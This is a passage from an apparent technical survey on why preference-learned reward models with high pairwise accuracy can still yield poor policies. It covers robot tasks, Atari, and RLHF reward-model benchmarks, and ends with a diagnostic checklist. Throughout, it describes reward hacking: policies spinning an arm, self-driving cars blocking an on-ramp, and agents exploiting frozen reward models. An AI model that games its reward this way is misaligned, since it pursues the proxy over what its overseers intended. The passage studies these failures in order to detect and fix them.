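A misleading feature can't produce high accuracy and a negative Kendall's tau on the same pairs of trajectories, because $\tau_K = 2a - 1$. It can explain the mismatch only if the experimenter computed the accuracy on data where the feature matches the reward and the correlation on data where it doesn't. In the Procgen experiments, backgrounds could have had this effect if the accuracy came from training levels and the correlations from test levels. Some features match the reward on every level. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) mentions that the coin in CoinRun is always on the right. Testing on new levels therefore wouldn't reveal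 a model that rewards running to the right, and it might not reveal one that rewards the passage of time.

### High accuracy and reversed returns in three robot tasks

Tien and colleagues also studied two other robots. In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to bring its tip to a target, and in Itch Scratching, a robot has to scratch a spot on a person's arm. For each task, the team trained an expert policy on the true reward and made it act at random for anywhere from none to all of its steps. They labelled every pair from 324 of the resulting trajectories by true return, which gives $324 \times 323 / 2 = 52{,}326$ comparisons. Because they compared whole trajectories, the problems with snippets don't apply.

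They next trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each, and scored both policies with both rewards. The results are averages over three seeds:

| Task | Test accuracy | Policy trained on | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| | | True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
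| Feeding | 0.976 | Learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| | | True reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | Learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| | | True reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward ranks the worse policy higher, even though it ordered 93% to 98% of the test pairs correctly. If trajectories from the two policies were pooled, the learned and true rewards would probably be negatively correlated.

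The learned returns also rule out the simpler explanation that the reward was fine and the reinforcement learning failed, because a policy that failed to maximise the learned reward would have a low learned return. This did happen on HalfCheetah, a running task, with the largest training set. The policy trained on the true reward had a learned return of 816, while the policy trained on the learned reward had only 191, so the learned reward ranked the two policies correctly. The true reward in HalfCheetah depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model could observe directly.

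Adding more comparisons of the same kind did not reliably fix the problem. In Reacher, increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the test accuracy from 0.939 to 0.966, but the true return of the resulting policy fell from −13.3 to −42.7. In Feeding, the true return rose from −153.0 to −27.4, still far below 128.9.

### Distractors, hidden causes and noisy labels

The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun very fast. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the action, but the learned model also received joint angles and speeds. High speed coincided with slightly higher reward in the training data, so the model gave speed a small positive weight.

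A small weight on a feature can matter a lot if a policy can make the feature large. For example, a reward model might add 0.01 per unit of speed. If speeds in the training data stay below 5, this adds less than 0.05 per step and rarely changes the order of two trajectories. A policy that spins at a speed of 200 gains 2 per step, which could easily exceed the reward for reaching the target.

When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs, performance in Reacher improved drastically, and the more of these inputs they left in, the worse it got. Removing them did not help in Feeding, where the main error involved the spoon's position, an input the model needs. The fix requires an experimenter to know which inputs are irrelevant, and it doesn't prevent a model from misusing a relevant one.

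Leaving out a relevant input can also make the learned reward worse. When the reward model for Feeding could not observe the food, the resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded only 4% of the time. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food either, so the missing information was important for learning the reward but hardly mattered for performing the task. With full information, the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded 97% of the time in this experiment, compared with 60% in the main results, so results for Feeding evidently vary a lot between set-ups.

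In Itch Scratching, the model's inputs contained all the necessary information, but the model could not combine it. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right area, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. More data and larger networks didn't solve the problem. Adding a single input indicating whether the robot had just scratched successfully sharply improved performance.

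Two simulated labellers produced far worse policies than perfect labels did, although test accuracy was at least as high. One followed the Bradley–Terry model, so it made mistakes mainly on close pairs, and it mislabelled under 3% of pairs overall. The other made no mistakes but skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor. This may have hurt because it removed evidence about bad behaviour. Label noise was less harmful in the earlier results for T-REX on Hopper and for most of the Atari games tested by Ibarz and colleagues.

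The team also measured how far each learned reward was from the true one with EPIC, a distance between reward functions that a later section explains. Its value depends on the data over which the experimenter computes it. They used the reward model's training data and then the data that a policy generates during reinforcement learning. Lower values mean a closer match:

| Reward model | Distance on training data | Distance on the policy's data |
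|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| All causes visible | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Some causes hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |

The model trained on noisy labels looks better than the one trained on perfect labels on the training data, but worse on the policy's data. The same reversal occurs when the larger network is compared with the smaller one. The gap between noisy and perfect labels is only about 0.03 on each set of data, so the reversal for network size is stronger evidence. Hidden causes gave a worse distance on both sets, so the training data can expose some faults.

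### Why training a policy finds the errors

Suppose an agent can choose between 1,000 behaviours. The reward model correctly scores 999 of them between 0 and 10, but gives a score of 50 to the other one, which is worthless. Only 0.2% of all pairs include the worthless behaviour, so the model ranks at least 99.8% of pairs correctly. But a policy that maximises the learned reward will choose the worthless behaviour every time.

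The same argument works for average errors. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average size of $\hat r - r$ over the training data, and suppose that no step is more than $C$ times as common under a policy as it is in those data. The average error on that policy's steps is then at most $C\varepsilon$. Write $J$ and $\hat J$ for a policy's average true and learned reward per step, $\pi^*$ for the best policy under the true reward and $\hat\pi$ for the best under the learned one. Then

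$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big] \le 2C\varepsilon$$

The middle bracket can't be positive, because $\hat\pi$ maximises the learned reward, and each of the other two is at most $C\varepsilon$.

With an average error of 0.01 and $C = 2$, using the learned reward loses at most 0.04 reward per step. But if $\hat\pi$ spends all its time on something that makes up 0.1% of the training data, $C$ is 1,000 and the limit is 20. The loss can be large in that case, because an error of 10 on that behaviour and none elsewhere still averages 0.01.

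*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a low enough expected error guarantees a good policy, but that for any fixed error there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model with that error can still lead to a very bad policy. The error required depends on the rarest steps in the data. If the rarest makes up a share $p$, then $C$ can be as large as $1/p$. In a game played from raw pixels, most possible observations never occur in the training data, so the guarantee is useless.

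### Reward models that fail when a new agent uses them

Ibarz and colleagues saw this happen in Atari games. In their normal runs, the reward model kept learning from new labels while the agent trained. For a separate test, they froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any of the nine games, even though it had a finished reward model from the start, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

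In those three games, the learned return kept rising while the game score fell sharply, because the agent had found loopholes in the reward model. Trajectories saved during such a run would show a strongly negative correlation between learned and true return. Yet over long stretches of the original agent's play, rewards learned from synthetic labels had generally matched the score well. The team plotted only one run per game for the frozen models, so the curves don't show how often this happens. They suspect that agents exploited rewards the model gave slightly too early or too late, an error that is hard to see when rewards are added up over long stretches.

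McKinney and colleagues examined what makes such failures more likely. They trained a policy and a reward model together on HalfCheetah with 2,000 comparisons. They varied only how long the policy trained between rounds of labelling, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. They then froze each reward model and trained new policies on it, with 50 runs for each setting. When the original policy had trained for longer, it performed better, but the new policies trained on its reward model performed worse.

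The labelled data may explain this. With 8 million steps, the original policy improved so quickly that most of the snippets came from good running, whereas with 1 million they covered poor, middling and good running more evenly. A new policy starts by moving at random, so it gets poor guidance from a reward model trained on few comparisons between bad movements and slightly better ones. McKinney and colleagues present this as a hypothesis. In a simple grid world, they found that longer training didn't make the retrained policies worse.

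A good original policy is therefore weak evidence that the reward model used to train it is accurate. The reward model only had to favor changes that improved that policy at each stage, and new labels could correct the reward model's errors during training.

### Why seeds that agree on test pairs disagree elsewhere

Another of the team's experiments shows how a reward model behaves outside its training data. In a grid world with an inside room and an outside room joined by a narrow gap, the agent earns reward for staying inside. The original policies stayed inside, so the training data included few comparisons from the outside room.

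The loss adjusts a network's outputs only on the steps in the labelled pairs. On other steps, the output depends on how the network generalises, which varies with its random initial weights. Two networks trained from different seeds can therefore rank every inside pair the same way but give completely different rewards outside. If a model's highest reward is a spurious one in the outside room, the best policy under that model goes there. With single reward models, some retrained policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many earned close to nothing.

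Chen and colleagues got similarly erratic results by planting misleading features in six small grid-world tasks. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. Agents that walk straight to the goal and stop there end up with calm water, so a reward model may learn to reward calm water, which an agent can get by standing still anywhere. In a version with lava, policies trained with standard preference learning had an average return of 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8 over five seeds. The main difference between seeds was whether the reward model had learned the goal or the misleading feature. If a reward model's correlation with the true reward is 0.6 with one seed and −0.6 with another, and the test set is large enough to rule out chance, the cause may be the same.

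Language-model reward models behave the same way. *Helping or Herding?* trained 25 models on the same comparisons of summaries, using five seeds for pretraining and five for the later training on preferences. At the largest of three sizes, their average accuracy was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Their rankings agreed even less on the outputs of a language model trained on one of the reward models.

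### Broader data and stated reasons

The most direct remedy is to collect data in which the coincidence fails. Hwang and colleagues trained one reward model on four tasks together. The larger cube was red in two of them and blue in the other two, so colour alone no longer predicted the label. They also tried adding a reason to each label, "the cube is larger", and a loss that makes the preference depend on the part of the model's internal representation that matches the reason. These are the accuracies on images after the colours were swapped:

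| Task | Trained on one task | Trained on four tasks | Four tasks with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 17% | 53% | 96% |
| Push | 61% | 87% | 100% |
| Place | 46% | 83% | 100% |
| Pull | 5% | 59% | 98% |

Varying the colour helped a lot, though performance on two of the four tasks remained close to chance. Adding reasons nearly solved the problem, but the researchers generated these automatically and they were always correct, whereas reasons from people may not be. In a related experiment with numerical inputs, raising the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 only slightly helped the models without reasons.

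Someone would have to think of putting the spoon behind the head to fix the feeding robot this way. An algorithm can do part of the search for such examples. Chen and colleagues selected trajectories whose position in the ranking would most reduce the model's uncertainty, and inferred many other comparisons from each answer. In the lava task, this raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7 and cut the standard deviation from 12.8 to 2.0. The statistical evidence is weak because each task had only five seeds, and the method may be sensitive to labelling mistakes.

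### New labels during training

When people label the policy's own behaviour as it trains, the comparisons cover the kind of behaviour the policy is moving towards. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. With continuing labels, the true score sometimes dropped temporarily while the learned reward rose, but labellers could mark the new behaviour as bad once it became common.

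Tien and colleagues had less success. They started with a reward model trained on existing comparisons, then ran 50 rounds, each time adding comparisons that involved ten trajectories from the latest policy. Test error stayed very low, but the policies were still poor. The two results may differ because the tasks and training schedules were different, but neither study isolates the reason. The experiments with frozen models show that online labels can produce a good policy without producing a reusable reward.

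### Ensembles and penalties for leaving the data

Averaging several reward models reduces the errors on which they disagree. If each of $k$ models has errors with variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{k}\right)$$

With five models and unrelated errors, the standard deviation falls by 55%. With a correlation of 0.8, it falls by only 8%.

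In the world with two rooms, the errors outside came largely from random initialisation, and averaging five models worked very well, with every retrained policy doing at least as well as the original. Language models share more of their errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, choosing the best of many summaries with a single reward model beat the starting policy 85% of the time, according to a larger reward model. An ensemble with five different pretraining seeds raised this to 90%. But after training on such an ensemble, an assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data. Averaging could not prevent this because the members all scored lists higher.

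Penalising a policy for leaving the training data keeps $C$ small in the bound above, but it made the policies worse when Tien and colleagues tried it. They trained a classifier to distinguish the reward model's training data from a policy's data, used it to estimate how far a new policy had moved away, and subtracted a multiple of that estimate, from 0.01 to 10, from the reward. The classifier was also a learned model, which they did not update, and the agent seems to have exploited it too.

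Penalizing a policy for departing from a reference policy can also limit how well it performs. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tested such penalties in four tasks where the reference policy was mediocre, and the method described below matched or beat them in every task. Fluri and colleagues show that even with these penalties, a low error on the training data doesn't guarantee a good policy.

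### Repairing a hand-written reward

That method starts from a reward that a person has written and learns only a correction from comparisons. In a traffic task, for example, the written reward was the average speed of the cars, and the self-driving cars maximised it by blocking the on-ramp so that no other cars could join the motorway. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and compares that policy's trajectories with those of the reference policy. The comparisons therefore concentrate on whatever the policy is currently exploiting.

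The loss keeps the correction small on pairs that the written reward already orders correctly. On other pairs, it favours lowering the worse trajectory's reward over raising the better one's. This suits written rewards that are too high for some bad behaviour, although the method also worked with rewards that were too low.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* also tested whether new policies could learn from the repaired rewards, as McKinney's team had done. Policies retrained with new random seeds came close to the best possible performance in traffic control, insulin dosing and pandemic policy. All the labels were simulated, and a good starting reward mattered. In a small grid world, the method did not recover a near-optimal policy when it started from a random network instead of the written reward. Training for much longer than during the repair did not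 hurt performance in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but the insulin policy eventually got worse, so the researchers suggest training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair.

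## What pairwise accuracy predicts for language models

Researchers who train language models also judge reward models mostly by pairwise accuracy. Most of their studies compute an across-model correlation: they train a language model on each of many reward models, then compare the reward models' accuracy with the quality of the resulting language models. The Procgen puzzle instead concerns a within-model correlation, between the learned and the true reward that one model's trajectories or responses receive.

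Across reward models, accuracy can correlate negatively with improvement from training even if each model's reward correlates positively with the true reward. Suppose three reward models have accuracies of 70%, 75% and 80%, and the language models trained on them improve by 3, 2 and 1 points. The correlation between accuracy and improvement is −1, yet each reward model orders most pairs correctly, with Kendall's tau values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on the pairs used to measure accuracy. A finding that accuracy fails to predict training results therefore shows that accuracy leaves out something that matters for training, but it isn't evidence that a learned reward correlates negatively with the true reward.

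An early report, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), found that more accurate reward models don't necessarily produce better language models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a language model on a learned reward. Later work has found several reasons for this result.

### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect learned versions of it, which gives $10 \times 9 = 90$ pairs of a true and a learned reward without any human labels.

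The team measured accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected response. They used every learned reward in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes $n$ responses to a prompt (here 1,280) and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The language model itself doesn't change. The other way was reinforcement learning with PPO. Write $J$ for the average true reward, $\pi_0$ for the original policy, $\hat\pi$ for the policy optimised on the learned reward and $\pi^*$ for one optimised on the true reward with the same settings. The outcome is then

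$$\frac{J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

A value of 1 means that the learned reward worked as well as the true one, and a negative value means that it made the responses worse. Accuracy had these correlations with the outcome:

| Coefficient | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall | 0.66 | 0.47 |

A linear fit on accuracy explains about 57% of the variance in outcomes for best-of-n and 41% for PPO (Pearson's coefficient squared), and reward models of similar accuracy often led to quite different results. The 90 pairs also come from only ten models, so they are far from independent.

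Flipped labels are a rather favourable test of accuracy as a predictor, since the models differ mainly in how much noise they learned from. Wen and colleagues also compared reward models trained on different amounts of data. Accuracy predicted best-of-n results less well for these models than for models of different sizes trained on the same data.

They also worked out what accuracy would predict if the learned reward were the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Each point of learned reward that a policy gains would then raise the true reward by a fixed fraction of a point on average. By the arcsine formula in the section on accumulated errors, this fraction is $\sin^2\big(\pi(a - \tfrac12)\big)$ for an accuracy of $a$, or 0.65 at 80% and 0.35 at 70%. It is never negative, so stronger selection should never lower the average true reward, but in the experiments it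 sometimes did. With one model as the true reward, the true score hardly ever fell as $n$ grew. With another, it fell for nearly every learned reward, including some about as accurate as those tested with the first. Wen and colleagues suspect that effects more complex than independent, normally distributed noise were involved.

### Which comparisons to test on

How well accuracy worked as a predictor depended on which responses Wen and colleagues compared. They ranked many responses to each prompt by true reward and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy predicted best on pairs of middling and poor responses for best-of-n, and on pairs of top and middling responses for PPO. They suggest that PPO changes the policy more, so the policy ends up producing responses near the top of the ranking, which the reward model then has to judge correctly.

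The correlation also depended on the prompts. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on mathematics, while accuracy on the other four kinds of prompt had correlations of only 0.24 to 0.34. This advantage disappeared with PPO, where the correlation for mathematics was just 0.15. The correlation for PPO fell steadily as the team replaced more of the test prompts with reworded ones.

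One of their experiments connects the two kinds of correlation. They sampled five responses per prompt, computed the within-model correlation for each prompt, averaged it, and checked how well this average predicted the outcome:

| Measure of the reward model | Spearman with best-of-n outcome | Spearman with PPO outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy, five responses per prompt | 0.66 | 0.67 |
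| Within-model Pearson, five responses | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Within-model Kendall, five responses | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Replacing accuracy with a correlation gained almost nothing once both used the same responses, as the identity $\tau_K = 2a - 1$ would suggest. If accuracy is a poor guide to training, a within-prompt correlation on the same data is therefore unlikely to be much better.

### Equal accuracy, different speed

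Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are, and training depends on it. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this through reward variance, which is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\hat r(x, y)\big]$$

Here $y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)$ means that the response $y$ is sampled from the policy $\pi$ given the prompt $x$. The variance is high if the reward model gives clearly different rewards to the responses that the policy is likely to generate.

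In a constructed example, a policy gives a fair answer half the time and a good answer half the time, and almost never writes gibberish. Two reward models score the three responses like this:

| Response | Share of responses | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Almost 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Fair | 50% | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Good | 50% | 1 | 1 |

Both models rank every pair correctly, so their accuracy is 100%, and both give rewards from 0 to 1. But in Model 2, nearly all of that range is the gap between a response that the policy never writes and the responses it does write. Model 2's reward variance is $0.01^2 = 0.0001$, compared with $0.4^2 = 0.16$ for Model 1.

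Policy gradient methods such as PPO raise the probability of responses that score above the policy's average and lower that of the rest. In the simplest version, a response's logit (the number from which the policy computes its probability) changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage (its reward minus the average). For the good answer, this rate is $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ under Model 1 and $0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.005$ under Model 2, so learning starts 40 times more slowly under Model 2. Dividing the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation would remove the difference in this example. Putting both models on the same overall scale would not remove it, because their overall scales already match.

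Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the average reward variance to the power $-1/3$. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The result applies to improvement in any reward, including the true one, however accurate the reward model is.

For their experiments they needed a true reward, so they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in that role. They trained a language model, Pythia-2.8B, on several learned rewards, on ArmoRM itself, and on a version of ArmoRM with its order intact but its scores squeezed together:

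| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's own responses | 0.63 | 66% |
| Learned from other models' responses | 0.31 | 59% |
| ArmoRM | 0.26 | 100% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.11 | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned rewards worked better than training on ArmoRM directly. That advantage faded with longer training, because the true reward levelled off sooner under learned rewards and could start to fall.

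After one pass, the gain in true reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. The experiment used only a handful of reward models, and one was built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, so the negative correlation for accuracy is partly a result of the design.

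High reward variance doesn't guarantee a rise in true reward either. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model tested and produced the largest gain in learned reward. But it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise correspondingly.

Low variance can explain a disappointing policy but not a negative within-model correlation, because the squeezed reward still has a Spearman correlation of 1 with the true reward on every prompt.

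### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

Accuracy also counts every wrong order as equally bad. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* divides reward errors by their effect on policy gradient training, and the reasoning follows from the same rule about probability times advantage. In one of its simulations, the policy can give five responses, and training on the true reward begins with these changes in their logits:

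| Response | Probability | True reward | Change under the true reward | Change if the mediocre response scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each of three bad ones | 15% | −1 | −0.15 | −0.015 |

Under the true reward, the logit of the mediocre response grows eight times as fast as that of the best response, because the policy writes the mediocre one ten times as often. The best response therefore becomes even rarer. Once nearly every response is mediocre, the average reward is close to 0.8, so the best response has an advantage of only 0.2, and the policy hardly ever writes it. Training stalls, and the paper proves that the stall can last arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start.

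Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1. Its accuracy over pairs with different true rewards, counting ties as half correct, drops from 100% to 79%. The error is still beneficial because the best response is now the only one that gains.

Other errors do little harm. If a response scores below the policy's average, it generally won't gain probability, so the size of the error in its score hardly matters. A wrong score for a response that the policy almost never writes also has little effect for a while. The guarantee for rare responses weakens exponentially with training time, so it is consistent with the cases in which policies eventually found and exploited errors in a frozen reward model.

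The most familiar harmful error is scoring a bad response above the best one. A subtler error is giving a middling score to a bad but common response, which can stall training just as the mediocre response did.

These results assume one prompt, a very simple policy and exact gradients. An experiment with a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, gives them some support. The model had to follow two formatting instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier and each earned half a point, the model could learn only the easy one. Rewarding only responses that followed both led it to learn both in about half the runs and neither in the rest.

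### How much harm-aware accuracy improves the prediction

The same work turns this classification into a new score. Harm-aware accuracy forgives a wrong order if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average learned reward $\bar V$ for that prompt. With $y^+$ for the preferred response and $y_k^-$ for the rejected ones, a comparison counts as correct if

$$\max_k \hat r(x, y_k^-) < \max\big\{\hat r(x, y^+),\ \bar V(x)\big\}$$

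To test it, the team trained four small language models on each of 13 public reward models, with three runs per combination. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses, and ArmoRM again served as the true reward. The team measured accuracy on 500 of the training prompts and, separately, on RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark in which the model must pick one correct response out of four. These are the Spearman correlations with the gain in true reward, calculated from the published results:

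| Language model | Accuracy on training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy on training prompts | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.89 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

Harm-aware accuracy helps with the two Llama models and makes almost no difference to the others. With 13 reward models, a coefficient has to be beyond about ±0.55 to be distinguishable from zero, and only the −0.89 in the table clearly meets that standard by itself. For OLMo, the reward model with the highest accuracy on RewardBench 2 produced the smallest gain, and the two with the lowest accuracy produced the largest gains.

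Neither score was consistently better for choosing a reward model. For Llama-3.2-3B, the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy produced the largest gain, while the most accurate one produced a gain 26% smaller. For OLMo, choosing by harm-aware accuracy gave a gain 22% below the best, compared with 16% when choosing by accuracy.

All 13 reward models ordered 78% to 86% of the UltraFeedback pairs correctly, so none ranked most of those pairs in the wrong order, even where the across-model correlation was negative. The narrow range of accuracies also weakens any across-model correlation.

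Of the 13 reward models, internlm2-1_8b-reward comes closest to ranking pairs well while correlating negatively with the true reward. Its accuracy was 83%, and it raised OLMo's true reward by 0.28, more than any other reward model did. But it lowered the true reward of Qwen by 0.97 and of Llama-3.2-1B by 1.95. A GPT model used as a judge chose the retrained Llama over the original in 0.9% of cases. If the learned reward rose in the Qwen and Llama runs, as it normally does in training, then pooling each model's responses from before and after training would give a negative correlation between learned and true reward, despite the 83% accuracy.

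### Why RewardBench 2 predicts selection but not training

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports what looks like the opposite result. In its experiment, 113 reward models each chose among 16 responses to prompts from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The reward models' scores on the benchmark had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with their results on these tests.

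Those were best-of-n results, however. When Malik and colleagues used 17 of their reward models for PPO, the pattern changed. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, which scored 54.1 before training:

| Reward models | Score on RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own model family, trained on similar prompts | 50 to 69 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three from the same family, trained on flipped labels | 6 to 42 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
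| Two from the same family, trained on other prompts | 66 to 67 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69 to 73 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

Very poor reward models did badly in PPO, so a low benchmark score is a useful warning. Among the nine well-matched models, a 19-point difference in benchmark score had no visible effect on PPO results. The three built on a different model had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results, but barely improved the policy in PPO. Across the 14 reward models that remain after excluding the three trained on flipped labels, the Spearman correlation between benchmark score and result is 0.67 for best-of-16 and −0.72 for PPO.

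Best-of-n selection uses only the order of responses that the original policy has already written, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Each question on RewardBench 2 is a best-of-four selection, so the benchmark unsurprisingly predicts best-of-16 performance. Pairwise comparisons don't determine the constant added to all the scores for a prompt, but this constant doesn't affect either selection. Training the policy also depends on the sizes of the scores, and it moves the policy towards responses that nobody tested the reward model on.

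Differences in prompts and model family explain much of the rest. Wen and colleagues found a clearly positive correlation even for PPO, but they measured accuracy on the same prompts they used to test the policies, and all their reward models and policies started from the same Llama model. The 13 public reward models in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* came from several families, and the prompts in RewardBench 2 differ from the training prompts. Malik and colleagues found that both differences lowered PPO results, and that the difference in model family lowered them more.

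It is still unclear why the family matters so much. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on, but did not test whether this causes the poor PPO results. They advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to the model one wants to train, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

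## Finding the cause in a given case

When a reward model ranks snippet pairs accurately but correlates negatively with the true reward, an experimenter can test most of the possible causes on saved trajectories. The tests below assume that the true reward is known, and they run from those that take minutes to those that need new training runs.

1. Compute the accuracy on every pair of the trajectories behind the correlation. Above two thirds, Spearman's coefficient can't be negative, so a negative Pearson coefficient must come from the sizes of the returns, usually a few extreme ones. Below 50%, the model really does misorder trajectories.
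2. Plot learned return against true return, with colours for episode length, level and agent. An isolated point suggests an outlier, and separate clouds suggest mixed groups.
3. Compare Pearson's coefficient with Spearman's and Kendall's. If all three are clearly negative, a few outliers aren't the cause.
4. Resample the trajectories to get a confidence interval. If it lies wholly below zero, an unlucky test set isn't the cause.
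5. Regress the learned return on the true return and the episode length. A length coefficient near zero rules out a constant added at every step.
6. Sum both rewards over stretches of equal length, from one snippet up to most of an episode. A constant cancels here, so if the correlation still turns negative as the stretches grow, small errors are adding up.
7. Score a time-only model on the same snippet pairs, and plot the average learned reward at each step. If time alone does no better than chance and the curve is flat, the model isn't rewarding the passage of time.
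8. Repeat the correlation within each level, starting state and range of skill. If it is negative in every group, mixing groups isn't the cause. If it is positive in every group, the model scores the groups on different scales, as it can when labellers judge regret.
9. Retrain the reward model, with several seeds, on snippet pairs labelled by their own true rewards. If the correlation stays negative, the original labels aren't the main cause.
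10. Train a new policy on the frozen reward model and score its trajectories with both rewards. If the learned return rises while the true return falls, the policy is exploiting errors in the reward model.

An easy early check for distribution shift is to compute the correlation on the reward model's training trajectories as well. If it is positive there and negative on the test set, the two sets differ in some way that affects the correlation.

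### A constructed case

Suppose an agent runs along an obstacle course and earns points for distance until it falls. All the numbers in this example are made up. A T-REX model trained on 50-step snippets orders 75% of held-out snippet pairs correctly, where each pair's label comes from the whole trajectories the snippets were cut from. Over 500 test trajectories, 50 on each of ten levels, its Pearson correlation with the true return is −0.60. The true returns have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, the episode lengths a mean of 800 steps and a standard deviation of 200, and the correlation between return and length is 0.75.

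The 500 trajectories form 124,750 pairs, and the model orders only 29.5% of them correctly. Kendall's tau is therefore −0.41. Spearman's coefficient is −0.58, and Pearson's coefficient has a 95% interval of −0.65 to −0.54. The scatter plot shows a single broad cloud that slopes downwards, with no isolated points. These results rule out outliers and chance. On the training trajectories the correlation is −0.59, so distribution shift is an unlikely cause.

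The colours in the plot give the first lead, because the longest episodes are all at the bottom. Learned return and length have a correlation of −0.98. The regression gives

$$\hat R = 1.0\,R - 0.20\,T$$

with standard errors of 0.02 and 0.001. Apart from 0.2 points missing at every step, the learned return follows the true one closely. By the formula in the section on constants, the correlation becomes negative below $-100/1{,}500 \approx -0.07$, so −0.20 is easily enough.

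A reward that falls over the course of an episode could produce a similar regression, so the experimenter also has to test for an effect of time. The step number alone orders 60% of the snippet pairs correctly, because later snippets come from longer episodes. But the model is still 74% accurate when both snippets start at the same step, and the average reward it predicts stays between −0.18 and −0.17 throughout the episode. Over stretches of equal length, the correlation with the true reward rises from 0.80 at 50 steps to 0.90 at 400, so errors aren't accumulating. Over whole episodes, the correlation ranges from −0.71 to −0.45 within the ten levels. It is about −0.4 in both the weaker and the stronger half of the trajectories, where the narrower range of returns weakens it.

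Retraining supports the same conclusion. With true snippet labels and the same initial weights, the correlation barely changes (−0.57) because the constant is still −0.17. With the original labels and a new seed, snippet accuracy is again 75%, but the constant happens to be +0.10 and the correlation is 0.88.

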